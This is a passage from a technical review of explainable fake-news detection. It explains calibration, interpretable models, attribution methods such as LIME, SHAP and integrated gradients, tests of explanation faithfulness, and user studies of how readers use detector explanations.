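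A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides the scores by a number chosen on validation data before converting them to probabilities. Dividing by 2 would bring the 0.95 back to 0.82, and the labels would stay the same. Mukhoti and colleagues combined temperature scaling with a modified error function that gives less weight to training examples the network already classifies confidently. In tests on images and text, the combination improved calibration, almost always without lowering accuracy.

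Temperature scaling is reliable only for data like the validation data. If a detector is perfectly calibrated on a collection in which half the articles are fake, a score of 0.95 there means odds of 19 to 1 that the article is fake. If only 10% of articles are fake where the detector is used, and nothing else changes, the odds for the same score fall to 19 × (0.1 / 0.9), or about 2.1 to 1. The probability that the article is fake is then about 0.68.

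Changes in style can do more damage. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, had three small language models label articles from PolitiFact, GossipCop and LUN without training the models on them. On the original articles, calibration error ranged from 0.016, for Llama 3 on LUN, to 0.289, for Qwen 2.5 on GossipCop. The researchers then tested the models on versions in which fake articles imitated respected outlets such as The New York Times and real ones imitated tabloids. Accuracy dropped to between 56% and 69% of its earlier level, and calibration error rose by 0.23 to 0.35. The models' confidence on LUN stayed near 0.95. On the most damaging of the four rewritten test sets, every model labelled fewer than half the articles correctly in every dataset.

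In a separate comparison, sensational or emotional rewrites caused most of the loss in calibration, while sober ones had little effect. GPT-3.5 produced the rewrites, so the result may partly reflect how that model writes sensational prose. Singh and colleagues also didn't check whether the rewrites would make the models worse at tasks other than judging news. They tested no CNNs, but a CNN has little besides wording to use, so its confidence is unlikely to be more robust than that of the models they tested.

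A well-calibrated score wouldn't replace an explanation of the verdict. If half the articles in a collection were fake, a detector that gave every article a score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help readers tell which articles were fake.

### What each person needs a reason for

A reader usually has to decide quickly whether to believe an article or share it. For that decision, it is most useful to know whether anyone has checked the article's claims and how often the detector is wrong about articles of this kind. Readers can't learn either from a list of phrases that raised the score.

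An author whose article is labeled fake needs a reason that is specific enough to contest and is the actual basis for the label. If the explanation cites the headline when the score came from a photo credit, the author will contest the wrong thing. A company may hesitate to give exact reasons because competitors could reconstruct its model from enough of them. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, offer a compromise for models made of rules. Under it, a lender that refuses loans to people with incomes below $5,000 could tell a 19-year-old applicant that the reason was "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". Zhong and colleagues count this as faithful because the lender could split its rule into two rules by age without changing any decision. But the applicant could easily conclude that being older would have helped. Similarly, an author given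 a reason with an irrelevant detail added could waste an appeal contesting that detail.

A moderator has to justify a decision. Szczepański, Pawlicki and colleagues (2021), in *New explainability method for BERT-based model in fake news detection*, compare this with police work, where an officer can't open proceedings solely on the basis of a system's output. Moderators also have information the detector lacks, such as a correction published by the outlet, and must decide how much it should change the verdict. Rudin describes the same difficulty with COMPAS, which doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but many may not know it is missing.

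Developers look for faults that affect many articles, so they need to see patterns across verdicts. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that had learned to rely on the word "portable", which appeared in images from one type of machine. A network that relies on the "(Reuters)" tag in the ISOT dataset has the same kind of fault. A developer who examined one verdict at a time might dismiss each instance as a one-off.

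### The case for models that need no explaining

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop attaching explanations to black boxes and instead build models that people can follow directly. If a second, simpler model always agreed with the black box, it could replace the black box. If it agrees 90% of the time, it misstates the black box's output in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which. Even if their outputs always matched, their reasons might differ. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

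Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate than black boxes, especially for structured data with meaningful features. In data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and number of past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin's reasoning is that when data are limited, many models are often almost equally accurate, and a large set of such models is likely to include an interpretable one. She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists or, more modestly, making their sellers report how accurate interpretable models are. She concedes that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

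One reply is that the argument about explanations goes too far. According to *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), an explanation of a black box can in principle be faithful, although it risks being a plausible story that misses the true causes. The list of 300 phrases and amounts, for example, accounts exactly for one verdict without replacing the network, and its weakness is its length. Szczepański and colleagues make a practical case for explanations. Their add-on works with a detector already in operation, without retraining or redesign, whereas Rudin's approach would mean starting again.

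A label on a news article is seldom a high-stakes decision for a reader, but it may be for a small publisher that loses its audience as a result. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends interpretable models by default where outcomes are noisy and such models have done well on similar problems. Fake news labels are noisy, and linear models have matched CNNs on several datasets.

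On those collections, using an opaque CNN instead of an interpretable model adds almost no accuracy, as Rudin's explanation predicts. Giving up a transformer can mean losing much more accuracy, because its lead can be as large as RoBERTa's on Fake or Real News. But part of such a lead may disappear on unfamiliar material, as DistilBERT's did on new subjects in ISOT.

### Interpretable detectors in practice

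A linear model is easy to inspect because each word has one weight. This helps developers look for faults, and Verma found "featured" and "getty" by reading the largest weights. It helps readers less, because the evidence can be spread over more words than they can follow. Verma's model still worked well without its 1,000 most heavily weighted words, so its evidence was spread over many small weights. According to Rudin, people can handle about seven items at once. A model with only seven words might work on a collection with obvious giveaways, but those giveaways would then be the only reasons it could show a reader.

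In *Explainable Tsetlin Machine framework for fake news detection with credibility score assessment*, Bhattarai, Granmo and Jiao (2021) used rules instead of weights to detect fake news. A Tsetlin machine learns clauses that require some words to be present and others absent, such as "build" and "wall" but not "take". During training, rewards and penalties determine which words each clause includes. Each clause that matches an article votes for or against a class. The machine was 87.1% accurate on PolitiFact articles and 84.2% on GossipCop, compared with 65.3% and 73.9% for a text CNN and 88% and 85% for BERT.

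The lead over the CNN is doubtful, because Bhattarai and colleagues took their baseline results from earlier papers, which may have used different selections of articles. The F1 they report on GossipCop, 0.896 against BERT's 0.79, must have been calculated for the real articles, because only 24% of the articles were fake and an F1 that high would otherwise be impossible with 84.2% accuracy. A program that called every article real would score 0.86 on that measure.

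The machine had 10,000 clauses, built from a vocabulary of 20,000 words for PolitiFact and 25,000 for GossipCop. A person can read any one clause, but the verdict is a vote among all the clauses that match. Most of the conditions in these clauses required a word to be absent. The most common signs of a true PolitiFact article included the absence of "trump", "profession" and "navigate", and it is hard to see how a reader could use the fact that an article doesn't contain "navigate". Bhattarai and colleagues demonstrated the model's interpretability with lists of frequent words but did not test whether readers could follow it.

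They also convert the vote into a "credibility score", which is confusingly higher for articles more likely to be fake. The scores are less extreme than those of XLNet, another transformer, but the user sets how steeply they rise with the vote margin. A margin of 90 votes gives 0.75 at the setting in their example and would give 0.90 at twice that setting, so the score can't be read as a probability unless its calibration is checked separately.

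*Deceptive Online Content Detection Using Only Message Characteristics* (Liang and Straub, 2021) describes a network of facts and rules that people design before training. Each fact has a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only how much each input counts towards a rule, so the system can't learn a connection that its designers left out. Liang and Straub trained it on a version of LIAR, using each statement's context, the speaker's background and the emotion expressed, but not the text itself. In Wang's experiments, such information about speakers and settings had added almost nothing to a CNN's accuracy. An accused author could follow a reason based on the speaker's background without technical knowledge, but could fairly object that it has no bearing on whether the statement is true.

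## How explanation methods trace a verdict to words

Developers can keep a CNN and explain its verdicts afterwards with a separate, post-hoc method. For text, these methods usually give each word a number, called an attribution, for how far it pushed the verdict towards fake or real. Some methods use the network's filters and weights, some only change the text and record the new score, and others measure how the score responds to small changes in the embeddings.

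The worked example is small enough to compare the methods by hand. In "shocking truth officials said", filters A and B each had a pooled score of 3. Their output weights were 1 and −0.5, so the fake score was 1.5 and the probability that the text was fake was 0.82.

### Tracing through the filters

O'Brien and colleagues worked backwards from their network's output. They multiplied each filter's pooled score by its output weight, ranked the filters by this product, and kept the top 20 for each article. For each of these filters, they highlighted the three words at the position with the highest score.

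In the worked example, this gives +3 for "shocking truth" and −1.5 for "officials said", which add up to the fake score of 1.5. Splitting each phrase's score by word, as Jacovi and colleagues did, gives "shocking" +2, "truth" +1, "officials" −0.5 and "said" −1.

The researchers kept 20 of the 128 filters, which may not account for the whole score, and some of the highlighted phrases may be accidental.

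O'Brien and colleagues then listed frequent words that appeared in the highlighted phrases of only one class. The fake list includes "covert", "inflammatory" and "lying", and the real list includes "narrow", "optimistic" and "legislation". They concluded that fake news has a subtle tendency to exaggerate. But the lists leave out every word that was useful in both classes, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is. They also contain words unrelated to exaggeration, such as "mailbox" and "oil" for fake news and "bridge" for real news.

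For networks with more than one layer after the pooling, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni adapted a method from image recognition and called it Grad-CAM-Text. It replaces the output weight with a derivative, which measures how fast the class's score changes when a filter's pooled score changes slightly. If sⱼ is the score of class j before the softmax and pₖ is the pooled score of filter k, the filter's effect is

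Eⱼₖ = max(∂sⱼ/∂pₖ, 0) × pₖ

The method scores each word by adding up the effects of all the selected phrases that contain it, then displays the non-overlapping phrases whose words have the highest totals. To find evidence against the class, it uses the negative derivatives. In the worked example, the derivatives equal the output weights, so "shocking" and "truth" get 3 each as evidence for "fake", and "officials" and "said" get 1.5 each as evidence against it. Because every word gets the full effect of its phrase, these totals can be used to rank phrases but do not add up to the score.

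Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and so on. If zᵢ is the value of unit i multiplied by the weight that connects it to the next unit, its share is

zᵢ / (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ + b)

where b is the constant. In the worked example, the shares are 3 / 1.5 = 2 for filter A and −1.5 / 1.5 = −1 for filter B. Multiplying them by the score of 1.5 gives +3 and −1.5, as in the MIT procedure.

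When Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze applied LRP to text CNNs, they noticed that the signs of the shares reverse when the sum is negative. Suppose four inputs contribute −3, 2, 1 and −1, which add up to −1. The first input has a share of −3 / −1 = 3, as if it had raised the sum. Multiplying the share by the negative sum would correct the sign, but multiplying it by a positive number, such as a probability, would not. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze therefore divide each contribution by the sum of the absolute values, here 7, which gives shares of −0.43, 0.29, 0.14 and −0.14. Each share then has the same sign as its contribution, although the shares no longer add up to 1.

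Several filters can select the same phrase, so the method adds up the shares of those filters. It then shortens the explanation by testing which phrases the label depends on. A phrase is necessary if the label changes when the filters that selected it are set to zero. A set of phrases is sufficient if the label stays the same when all the other phrases supporting it are removed and all the evidence against it is kept. "Shocking truth" is both necessary and sufficient in the worked example.

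One network labelled the sentence "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" unfavourable, although the researchers considered it favourable. The necessary phrase was "not". When they removed that word, the label changed to favourable and "very realistic" became the necessary phrase. The network had evidently learned to treat "not" as unfavourable in itself.

Max-pooling limits all these methods to the phrases the filters selected. If a network averages its filter scores over the text instead, every position contributes. A class activation map then scores each position by multiplying each filter's score there by that filter's output weight and adding the results. Guélorget, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *Combining vagueness detection with deep learning to identify fake news*, used this method on a detector with three layers of filters that each covered five positions. Each word's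 score therefore depends on up to 13 words, the word itself and six on either side.

### Changing the text and watching the score

Other methods need no access to the weights. The simplest is to delete a word and run the detector again. Without "shocking", filter A's highest score falls from 3 to 1. The fake score falls from 1.5 to −0.5, the probability falls to 0.38, and the label changes to "real".

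Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented a more thorough version called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It has four steps:

1. Make many variants of the article by deleting randomly chosen words.
2. Run the detector on each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight according to how similar it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the detector's output from which words are present.

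The weights of the linear model are the attributions. If x is the article, z a variant, f the detector and g the linear model, LIME minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,  with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D measures the distance between the texts, and σ determines how quickly a variant's influence falls with distance. LIME also limits the linear model to K words so that people can understand it.

A linear model can predict the worked text's fake score perfectly, because deleting any group of words changes the score by the sum of their separate effects. If allowed to use all four words, LIME would return +2, +1, −0.5 and −1. It would fit the probability less exactly, because the sigmoid is curved. Real articles are harder to fit, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the detector is highly nonlinear even among close variants of the article, there may be no linear model that is faithful to it.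 LIME can at least measure how well its model fits the variants and report this to the user.

Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze compared LIME with their version of LRP on two sentences and found nearly the same distribution of attributions. LIME also gave a small weight to the word "can", although no filter had selected it. They considered this an error, and random sampling could well have caused it. But deleting a word brings its neighbours together, and a filter may respond to the new phrase, so the deletion can have an effect even if the word played no part in the original calculation.

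SHAP, which stands for Shapley Additive Explanations, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the words as the members and the detector's output as the earnings. Imagine adding the words to an empty text in random order and noting how much the score changes with each one. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For a text of M words,

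φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, and |S| is the number of words in S. In the worked text, "shocking" adds 2 to the score no matter which words are already there, so its Shapley value is 2. The other words get +1, −0.5 and −1.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. First, the attributions and a fixed starting value must add up to the detector's output. Second, absent words must get an attribution of zero. Third, if the detector changes so that a word's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other words are present, that word's attribution must not fall. Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME's usual settings violate at least one of these conditions.

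Exact Shapley values require the detector's output for every subset of words. Four words have 16 subsets, but a 750-word article has 2⁷⁵⁰, so SHAP has to estimate the values from a sample. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does but weights the variants differently. A variant that keeps s of the M words has a weight of

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from M. With four words, variants that keep one or three words have a weight of 0.25 each, and those that keep two have 0.125. Kernel SHAP thus gives most weight to variants with almost no words or almost all of them, while LIME favours only those close to the original. Lundberg and Lee also found a shortcut for functions that take a maximum, as pooling does. The work grows with the square of the number of inputs instead of doubling with each additional one.

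A detector usually can't accept a text with gaps, so the results also depend on what replaces a missing word. Lundberg and Lee define the score for a set of words as the detector's average output when only those words are known. Programs approximate this average, for example by replacing each missing word with a blank.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when each input changes slightly, and the software that trains a network can already compute it. But the gradient at the article being classified can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the input accounts for the entire output. A detector that is almost certain of its verdict has the same problem,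 because the sigmoid is nearly flat when its output is close to 0 or 1.

Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline in which every embedding is zero. It increases all the embeddings in equal proportion until they reach their actual values and averages the gradient along the way. If x is the article's embedding matrix, x′ the baseline and F the detector, the attribution of the i-th number is

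(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

A word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of the numbers in its embedding. In practice, a program approximates the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points. The attributions must add up to the difference between the detector's outputs for the article and for the baseline, so a developer can check whether the program used enough points.

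In the worked text, the same two phrases have the highest scores along the whole path, so the gradient of the fake score is constant. The first number in the embedding of "shocking" rises from 0 to 2 with a gradient of 1, so the word gets +2. "Truth" gets 1 × 1 = +1, "officials" gets 1 × −0.5 = −0.5, and "said" gets 2 × −0.5 = −1. These values equal the Shapley values. When applied to the probability instead of the score, the method divides the rise from 0.50 to 0.82 among the words in the same proportions.

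A text whose embeddings are all zeros isn't a real text, but Sundararajan and colleagues defend it as a baseline because unimportant words tend to have small embeddings after training, so a zero embedding approximates the absence of a word.

### Where the methods disagree

The methods agree on the worked text because each word has the same effect whatever the others are. Suppose the writer now repeats the phrase, so that the text is "shocking truth officials said shocking truth". The repetition leaves the score at 1.5, but the methods divide the 3 points from filter A differently:

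| Method | First "shocking" | First "truth" | Second "shocking" | Second "truth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tracing, if ties go to the first copy | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Deleting one copy doesn't change the score, because the other still gives filter A its 3 points, but deleting both lowers the score to −1.5. Shapley values credit both copies, because whichever is added first raises the score, and each is added first in half of the orders. Standard LIME treats all copies of a word as one feature and deletes them together, so it would give +2 for "shocking" and +1 for "truth". Integrated gradients does not give a definite result, because the two copies tie at every point on the path and the result depends on how the software handles ties.

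These answers are all valid, but they can mislead someone who expects a different one. An author who saw only the first copy highlighted might delete it and find that the article was still labelled fake. The zeros in the first row might lead the author to conclude that the phrase had no effect on the label.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients credit the first input with the whole output, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result "somewhat subjective". They had argued that integrated gradients were the only method of their type to treat interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other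 researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Their paper supplies four new sets of conditions under which the method is unique within a class of attribution methods. Since Shapley values are also unique under their own conditions, such proofs can't settle which method to use.

The methods also disagree on real texts. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni explained a CNN's label for an Amazon review that began "OK but not what I wanted" and complained that the handles "didn't fit comfortably in my hand". The CNN had labelled the review favourable with a probability of 0.514. LIME listed "not" as evidence against this label, while LRP listed the word as evidence for it. Grad-CAM-Text listed "comfortably in my hand" as evidence for the label. The network's filters covered at most four words, so none could connect that phrase with "didn't". Grad-CAM-Text's explanation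 may therefore be accurate, even though the network's reason was poor.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the detector computed and plausible if it convinces a person, and it can be one without the other. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, proposed two tests of faithfulness. Both use the detector's probability P for the class it predicted:

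- **Comprehensiveness** is P(full text) − P(text without the highlighted words). It should be high, because the detector should lose confidence without the words that mattered.
- **Sufficiency** is P(full text) − P(highlighted words alone). It should be low, because those words should be enough to produce the verdict.

Suppose the explanation in the worked example is the single word "shocking". Removing it lowers the probability of "fake" from 0.82 to 0.38, so comprehensiveness is 0.44. Keeping only "shocking" gives a fake score of 2 and a probability of 0.88, so sufficiency is −0.06. Sufficiency is negative because this also removes "officials said", the evidence for "real".

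Both results depend on how many words the explanation includes. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids relying on a single number by averaging the loss of confidence as more of the top-ranked words are removed. Removing "truth" after "shocking" lowers the probability to 0.18, so the losses are 0.44 and 0.64, and their average is 0.54. Another test counts how many of the top words must be removed before the label flips, which is one in this example.

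DeYoung and colleagues scored three explanation methods on a classifier of film reviews, with a random ranking of the words for comparison. The table gives comprehensiveness and sufficiency, each averaged over several numbers of top-ranked words. It also gives agreement with the passages that people had marked as reasons, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with people |
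|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random ranking | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

Of the three methods, attention weights agreed best with people but had the lowest comprehensiveness. LIME was the most faithful, but its agreement with people was little better than chance. Choosing a method because its highlights look sensible could therefore mean choosing a less faithful one. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) makes the related point that explanations resembling people's own may not score well on these tests. It also reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, which matters when comparing papers.

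In *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski used three methods to explain the verdicts of their ISOT-trained CNN and an LSTM. They then tested each explanation by replacing its top-ranked words with blanks.

| Network | Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | AOPC | Words to flip | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.201 | 0.650 | 4.8 | 0.16 |
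| CNN | LIME | 0.173 | 0.226 | 0.616 | 5.0 | 0.74 |
| CNN | SHAP | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.528 | 4.9 | 1.25 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 0.014 | 0.503 | 0.441 | 9.9 | 24.34 |
| LSTM | LIME | 0.007 | 0.508 | 0.440 | 9.7 | 4.45 |
| LSTM | SHAP | 0.086 | 0.491 | 0.473 | 9.5 | 4.69 |

Integrated gradients did best on the CNN by every measure and were the fastest. On the LSTM, SHAP had the best scores and integrated gradients were by far the slowest. Siwek and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every network. They also advise against comparing scores between the two networks, because the scores depend on the classifier as well as the explanation.

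The rankings have three limitations. SHAP used only 100 variants of each article, while LIME used about 1,000, so SHAP might have done better with an equal number. The CNN averaged its filter scores instead of keeping the highest, so the results may not apply to detectors with Kim's design. The comparison also didn't include a random ranking, so readers can't tell how much of each score would have come from deleting words at random.

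A more serious problem is that the formulas for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC use the probability of "true", whichever class the detector predicted. Suppose that removing the right words lowers this probability from 0.95 to 0.45 for a real article and raises it from 0.05 to 0.55 for a fake one. Both explanations identify the words that mattered, but their comprehensiveness scores are 0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero. Oddly, the CNN's average loss of confidence with integrated gradients is also 0.650, more than twice its loss of 0.287 after all the chosen words were removed. Either confidence recovered as more words were removed, or the researchers computed the two scores differently.

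The number of words needed to flip the label doesn't have this problem, since a flip in either direction counts. By that measure, the three methods are almost equal on the CNN, at 4.8 to 5.0 words. The result suggests that a few words can decide the CNN's verdict on an ISOT article.

Siwek and colleagues rank words by the size of their attributions and ignore the sign, which can also distort the tests. In the worked example, "truth" (+1) and "said" (−1) tie for second place behind "shocking". If "said" is removed second, the probability of "fake" rises from 0.38 back to 0.62, and the label returns to "fake". The explanation would get a lower score because it correctly identified a word that counted against the verdict.

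All of these tests share a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out for images in 2017. Removing parts of an input, such as an article's most important words, produces something unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. Siwek and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their scores as relative. *LIME-LLM*, a 2026 method, addresses the problem by testing detectors with fluent counterfactuals, which are altered texts that still read naturally.

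### What a word's weight can reveal

Attributions are most useful to developers looking for dataset artefacts. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", a word from the message headers. The word occurred in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism. Removing the headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted often. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar fault in a CNN of Kim's design that predicted what kind of answer a question called for. Integrated gradients showed that it treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

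Guélorget and colleagues averaged the word scores from their fake news detector over many articles. They had trained it on ISOT, a Kaggle collection of fake news and a large collection of ordinary press articles, and its F1 was 0.955. Among adjectives and adverbs, "disgusting", "idiotic" and "shamelessly" were strong signs of fake news, but the strongest was "sociable", which occurred only 32 times and may have come from a feature of the web pages. The strongest signs of real news included "Carly", "Emily", "Experian" and "vSphere", names that the software had mistaken for adjectives or adverbs. These names suggest that the detector may have learned who and what the real articles were about.

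Readers can easily misread the same lists. A large weight means that a word influenced this detector, trained on this collection. It isn't evidence that any claim in the article is false. Guélorget and colleagues illustrate this with vague language, which their detector tended to associate with fake news. "The Eiffel Tower is a tall building" is vague and true, while "the Eiffel Tower is 96 meters high" is precise and false. The association was also modest, with a correlation of 0.21 between the "fake" label and the share of vague sentences, and 0.27 for subjective sentences.

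A short list of words can also leave out most of the basis for a verdict if the evidence is spread over many small weights, as in Verma's linear model. LIME would explain such a model with only K words. A separate weight for each word also can't describe how words jointly affect the verdict. Sundararajan and colleagues say their method doesn't address the interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

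### Explanations from evidence, comments and language models

Explanations can also come from evidence outside the article. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Coarse-to-fine Cascaded Evidence-Distillation Neural Network for Explainable Fake News Detection*, built CofCED, a detector that looks for evidence in news reports, blogs and other pages about the same claim. Such pages often appear sooner than a fact-check, which may take days. One of the paper's examples is the false claim that microwaving fabric masks is a good way to sanitise them.

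CofCED starts with up to 30 reports per claim and keeps the 12 or 18 most relevant, depending on the dataset. It then estimates the probability that each sentence in these reports belongs in the explanation:

P = sigmoid(relevance + richness + salience − redundancy)

Relevance measures how closely a sentence relates to the claim, richness measures how informative it is, and salience measures how important it is within its report. Redundancy measures how much the sentence repeats what CofCED has already selected. During training, the network learns to pick sentences that match the reasons fact-checkers gave, but once trained it doesn't need a fact-check. Yang and colleagues report that CofCED clearly outperformed earlier methods.

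A reader can check the selected sentences against their sources, which isn't possible with highlighted words. But the sentences may not be the full basis for the label. CofCED also uses the claim and a summary of all the retrieved reports to predict the label, so a report that the explanation leaves out can influence the verdict.

dEFEND, which Shu and colleagues presented in 2019, uses readers' comments as well as the article. It displays the sentences and comments to which its attention layer gives the most weight. A comment that points out an old photograph or links to a denial can be a real reason for doubt, but comments arrive late, like data on sharing, and anyone can write them. The use of attention is a weakness too, since DeYoung and colleagues cite many studies in which attention weights were not a faithful account of the prediction. In Yang and colleagues' tests, dEFEND's F1 was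 44% on claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, compared with 39% for a CNN, but on LIAR statements it was 18%, compared with 21%.

Some detectors are designed so that the passages they present as evidence are the ones they used. One part of the network selects passages, and a second part predicts the label from those passages alone. On DeYoung and colleagues' film review dataset, one detector of this type had an F1 of about 0.92, while a network that used the whole text had 0.97. Other differences between the networks may explain part of the gap. The passages show what the second part used, but not why they led it to that label.

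Large language models can write explanations in ordinary sentences. Siwek and colleagues describe systems that explain how a claim conflicts with verified evidence, which readers can follow far more easily than a coloured map of words. They warn that these explanations can contain invented facts, and that a model can give incorrect reasoning for a correct verdict.

A language model asked to explain a CNN's verdict from only the article and the label has no access to the filters or their scores. It could write a persuasive paragraph about missing sources when the label actually came from a photo credit. A model that explains its own verdict can also give good reasons that played no part in its choice of label. Fluent writing makes a rationale plausible, but it is not evidence that the rationale is faithful to how the model chose the label.

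Researchers can test generated rationales much as they test highlighted words. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) extends comprehensiveness and sufficiency to explanations written as sentences, for models that use both images and text. For a news detector, one could remove the evidence that the rationale cites and run the detector again. If the verdict and its probability stay the same, the detector probably didn't depend on that evidence, unless the article contains the same information elsewhere, as with the second "shocking truth".

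## What readers do with explanations

An explanation can accurately describe a detector's computation without helping the reader. Experiments with people have measured four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how often people judge articles correctly. Understanding is how well they know what the detector does, which researchers test by asking them to predict its next verdict or to rate their own understanding. Trust is how reliable they believe the detector is. Overreliance is accepting the detector's verdict when that verdict is wrong. A persuasive explanation shown with a wrong verdict may raise readers' trust and lower their accuracy.

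Few of these experiments used a CNN. The main exception, by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, tested CNNs that classified product reviews and scientific abstracts. Studies of news have used other detectors, chatbots, or mock-ups whose verdicts the researchers chose in advance, so their results apply to CNN detectors only by analogy.

### Explaining a CNN's verdicts

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compared nine ways of choosing which words or phrases to show people. Two picked them at random, as a baseline. The others were LIME, Grad-CAM-Text, decision trees that imitated the CNN, and two versions each (single words and n-grams) of LRP and of DeepLIFT, a related method that compares the text with a blank input. For the Amazon reviews, the judges were 367 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. For the abstracts, they were 121 graduates and postgraduate students in computer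 science, mathematics, physics and engineering. Each of the three tasks used 100 texts per collection, half of them misclassified. An explanation method gained 1 point for a confident right answer and 0.5 for a hesitant one, and lost the same amounts for wrong answers.

The first task tested whether people could spot the worse of two networks by showing them a text with each network's top three phrases highlighted and asking which network seemed more reasonable. On reviews, the better network had an F1 of 0.90, and the worse one, trained for a single pass, had 0.81. Grad-CAM-Text scored highest, at 0.07, but no method was significantly better than random highlighting, and people who judged the same pair agreed barely more often than chance. On abstracts, the worse network had trained on only one narrow field within each subject. The n-gram versions of LRP and DeepLIFT helped somewhat, with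 scores of 0.24 and 0.22, but only when both networks had labelled the abstract correctly.

Some of the difficulty came from how people judge explanations. When two explanations were about equally sensible, participants preferred the one with more highlighted text. This put the decision trees at a disadvantage, because the better network's tree usually relied on fewer phrases. Participants also marked down fragments that crossed a full stop, such as "algorithm. In this paper, we". A CNN's filters run across sentence boundaries, so a faithful display will sometimes contain such fragments.

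The second task tested whether an explanation justifies a label. People saw only the three fragments and guessed the label of the text the fragments came from. A method scored well if people guessed the CNN's label, whether or not that label was correct. The third task used texts that the CNN had classified with a confidence below 0.7. People saw the CNN's label, its probabilities and the fragments for and against that label, but not the text, and had to give the true label. The table shows the results for four of the methods on reviews.

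| Method | Guessing the CNN's label: CNN right | CNN wrong | Finding the true label: CNN right | CNN wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.53 | −0.43 |
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| LRP, n-grams | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.51 | −0.42 |

LIME was best overall at justifying labels, on both abstracts and reviews, but it justified wrong labels almost as well as right ones. This helps a developer who wants to know why the network made a mistake, but is less useful to a reader, who sees almost equally convincing words whether the label is right or wrong.

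In the third task, people's scores hardly depended on the explanation. Even when the explanation was random words, they did well when the CNN was right and badly when it was wrong, so they must mostly have accepted its label. They had little else to judge by without the text, so the task is weaker evidence of how people would behave with the article in front of them.

On abstracts, n-gram LRP scored highest on this task, at 0.17 overall, partly because its evidence for wrong labels was unconvincing. For example, the CNN gave one computer science abstract a probability of 0.48 for physics and 0.07 for computer science. LRP's evidence for physics included the machine learning terms "armed bandit settings with" and "derive policy gradients", and the participant confidently chose computer science. LIME, which scored −0.02 overall, found plausible words for both labels, which may have left people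 undecided.

### Accuracy with a news detector

Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, tested whether an assistant that explains its verdicts helps people share true news. Participants reviewed headlines with related articles and chose 12 true stories to share, skipping any they were unsure about. The assistant combined four detectors, none of them a CNN. Three used attention, and the fourth was a set of decision trees trained to imitate an LSTM. After exclusions, 201 people remained, each using one of five versions of the page:

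- no assistant
- a verdict and a confidence score
- the same with heatmaps of important keywords
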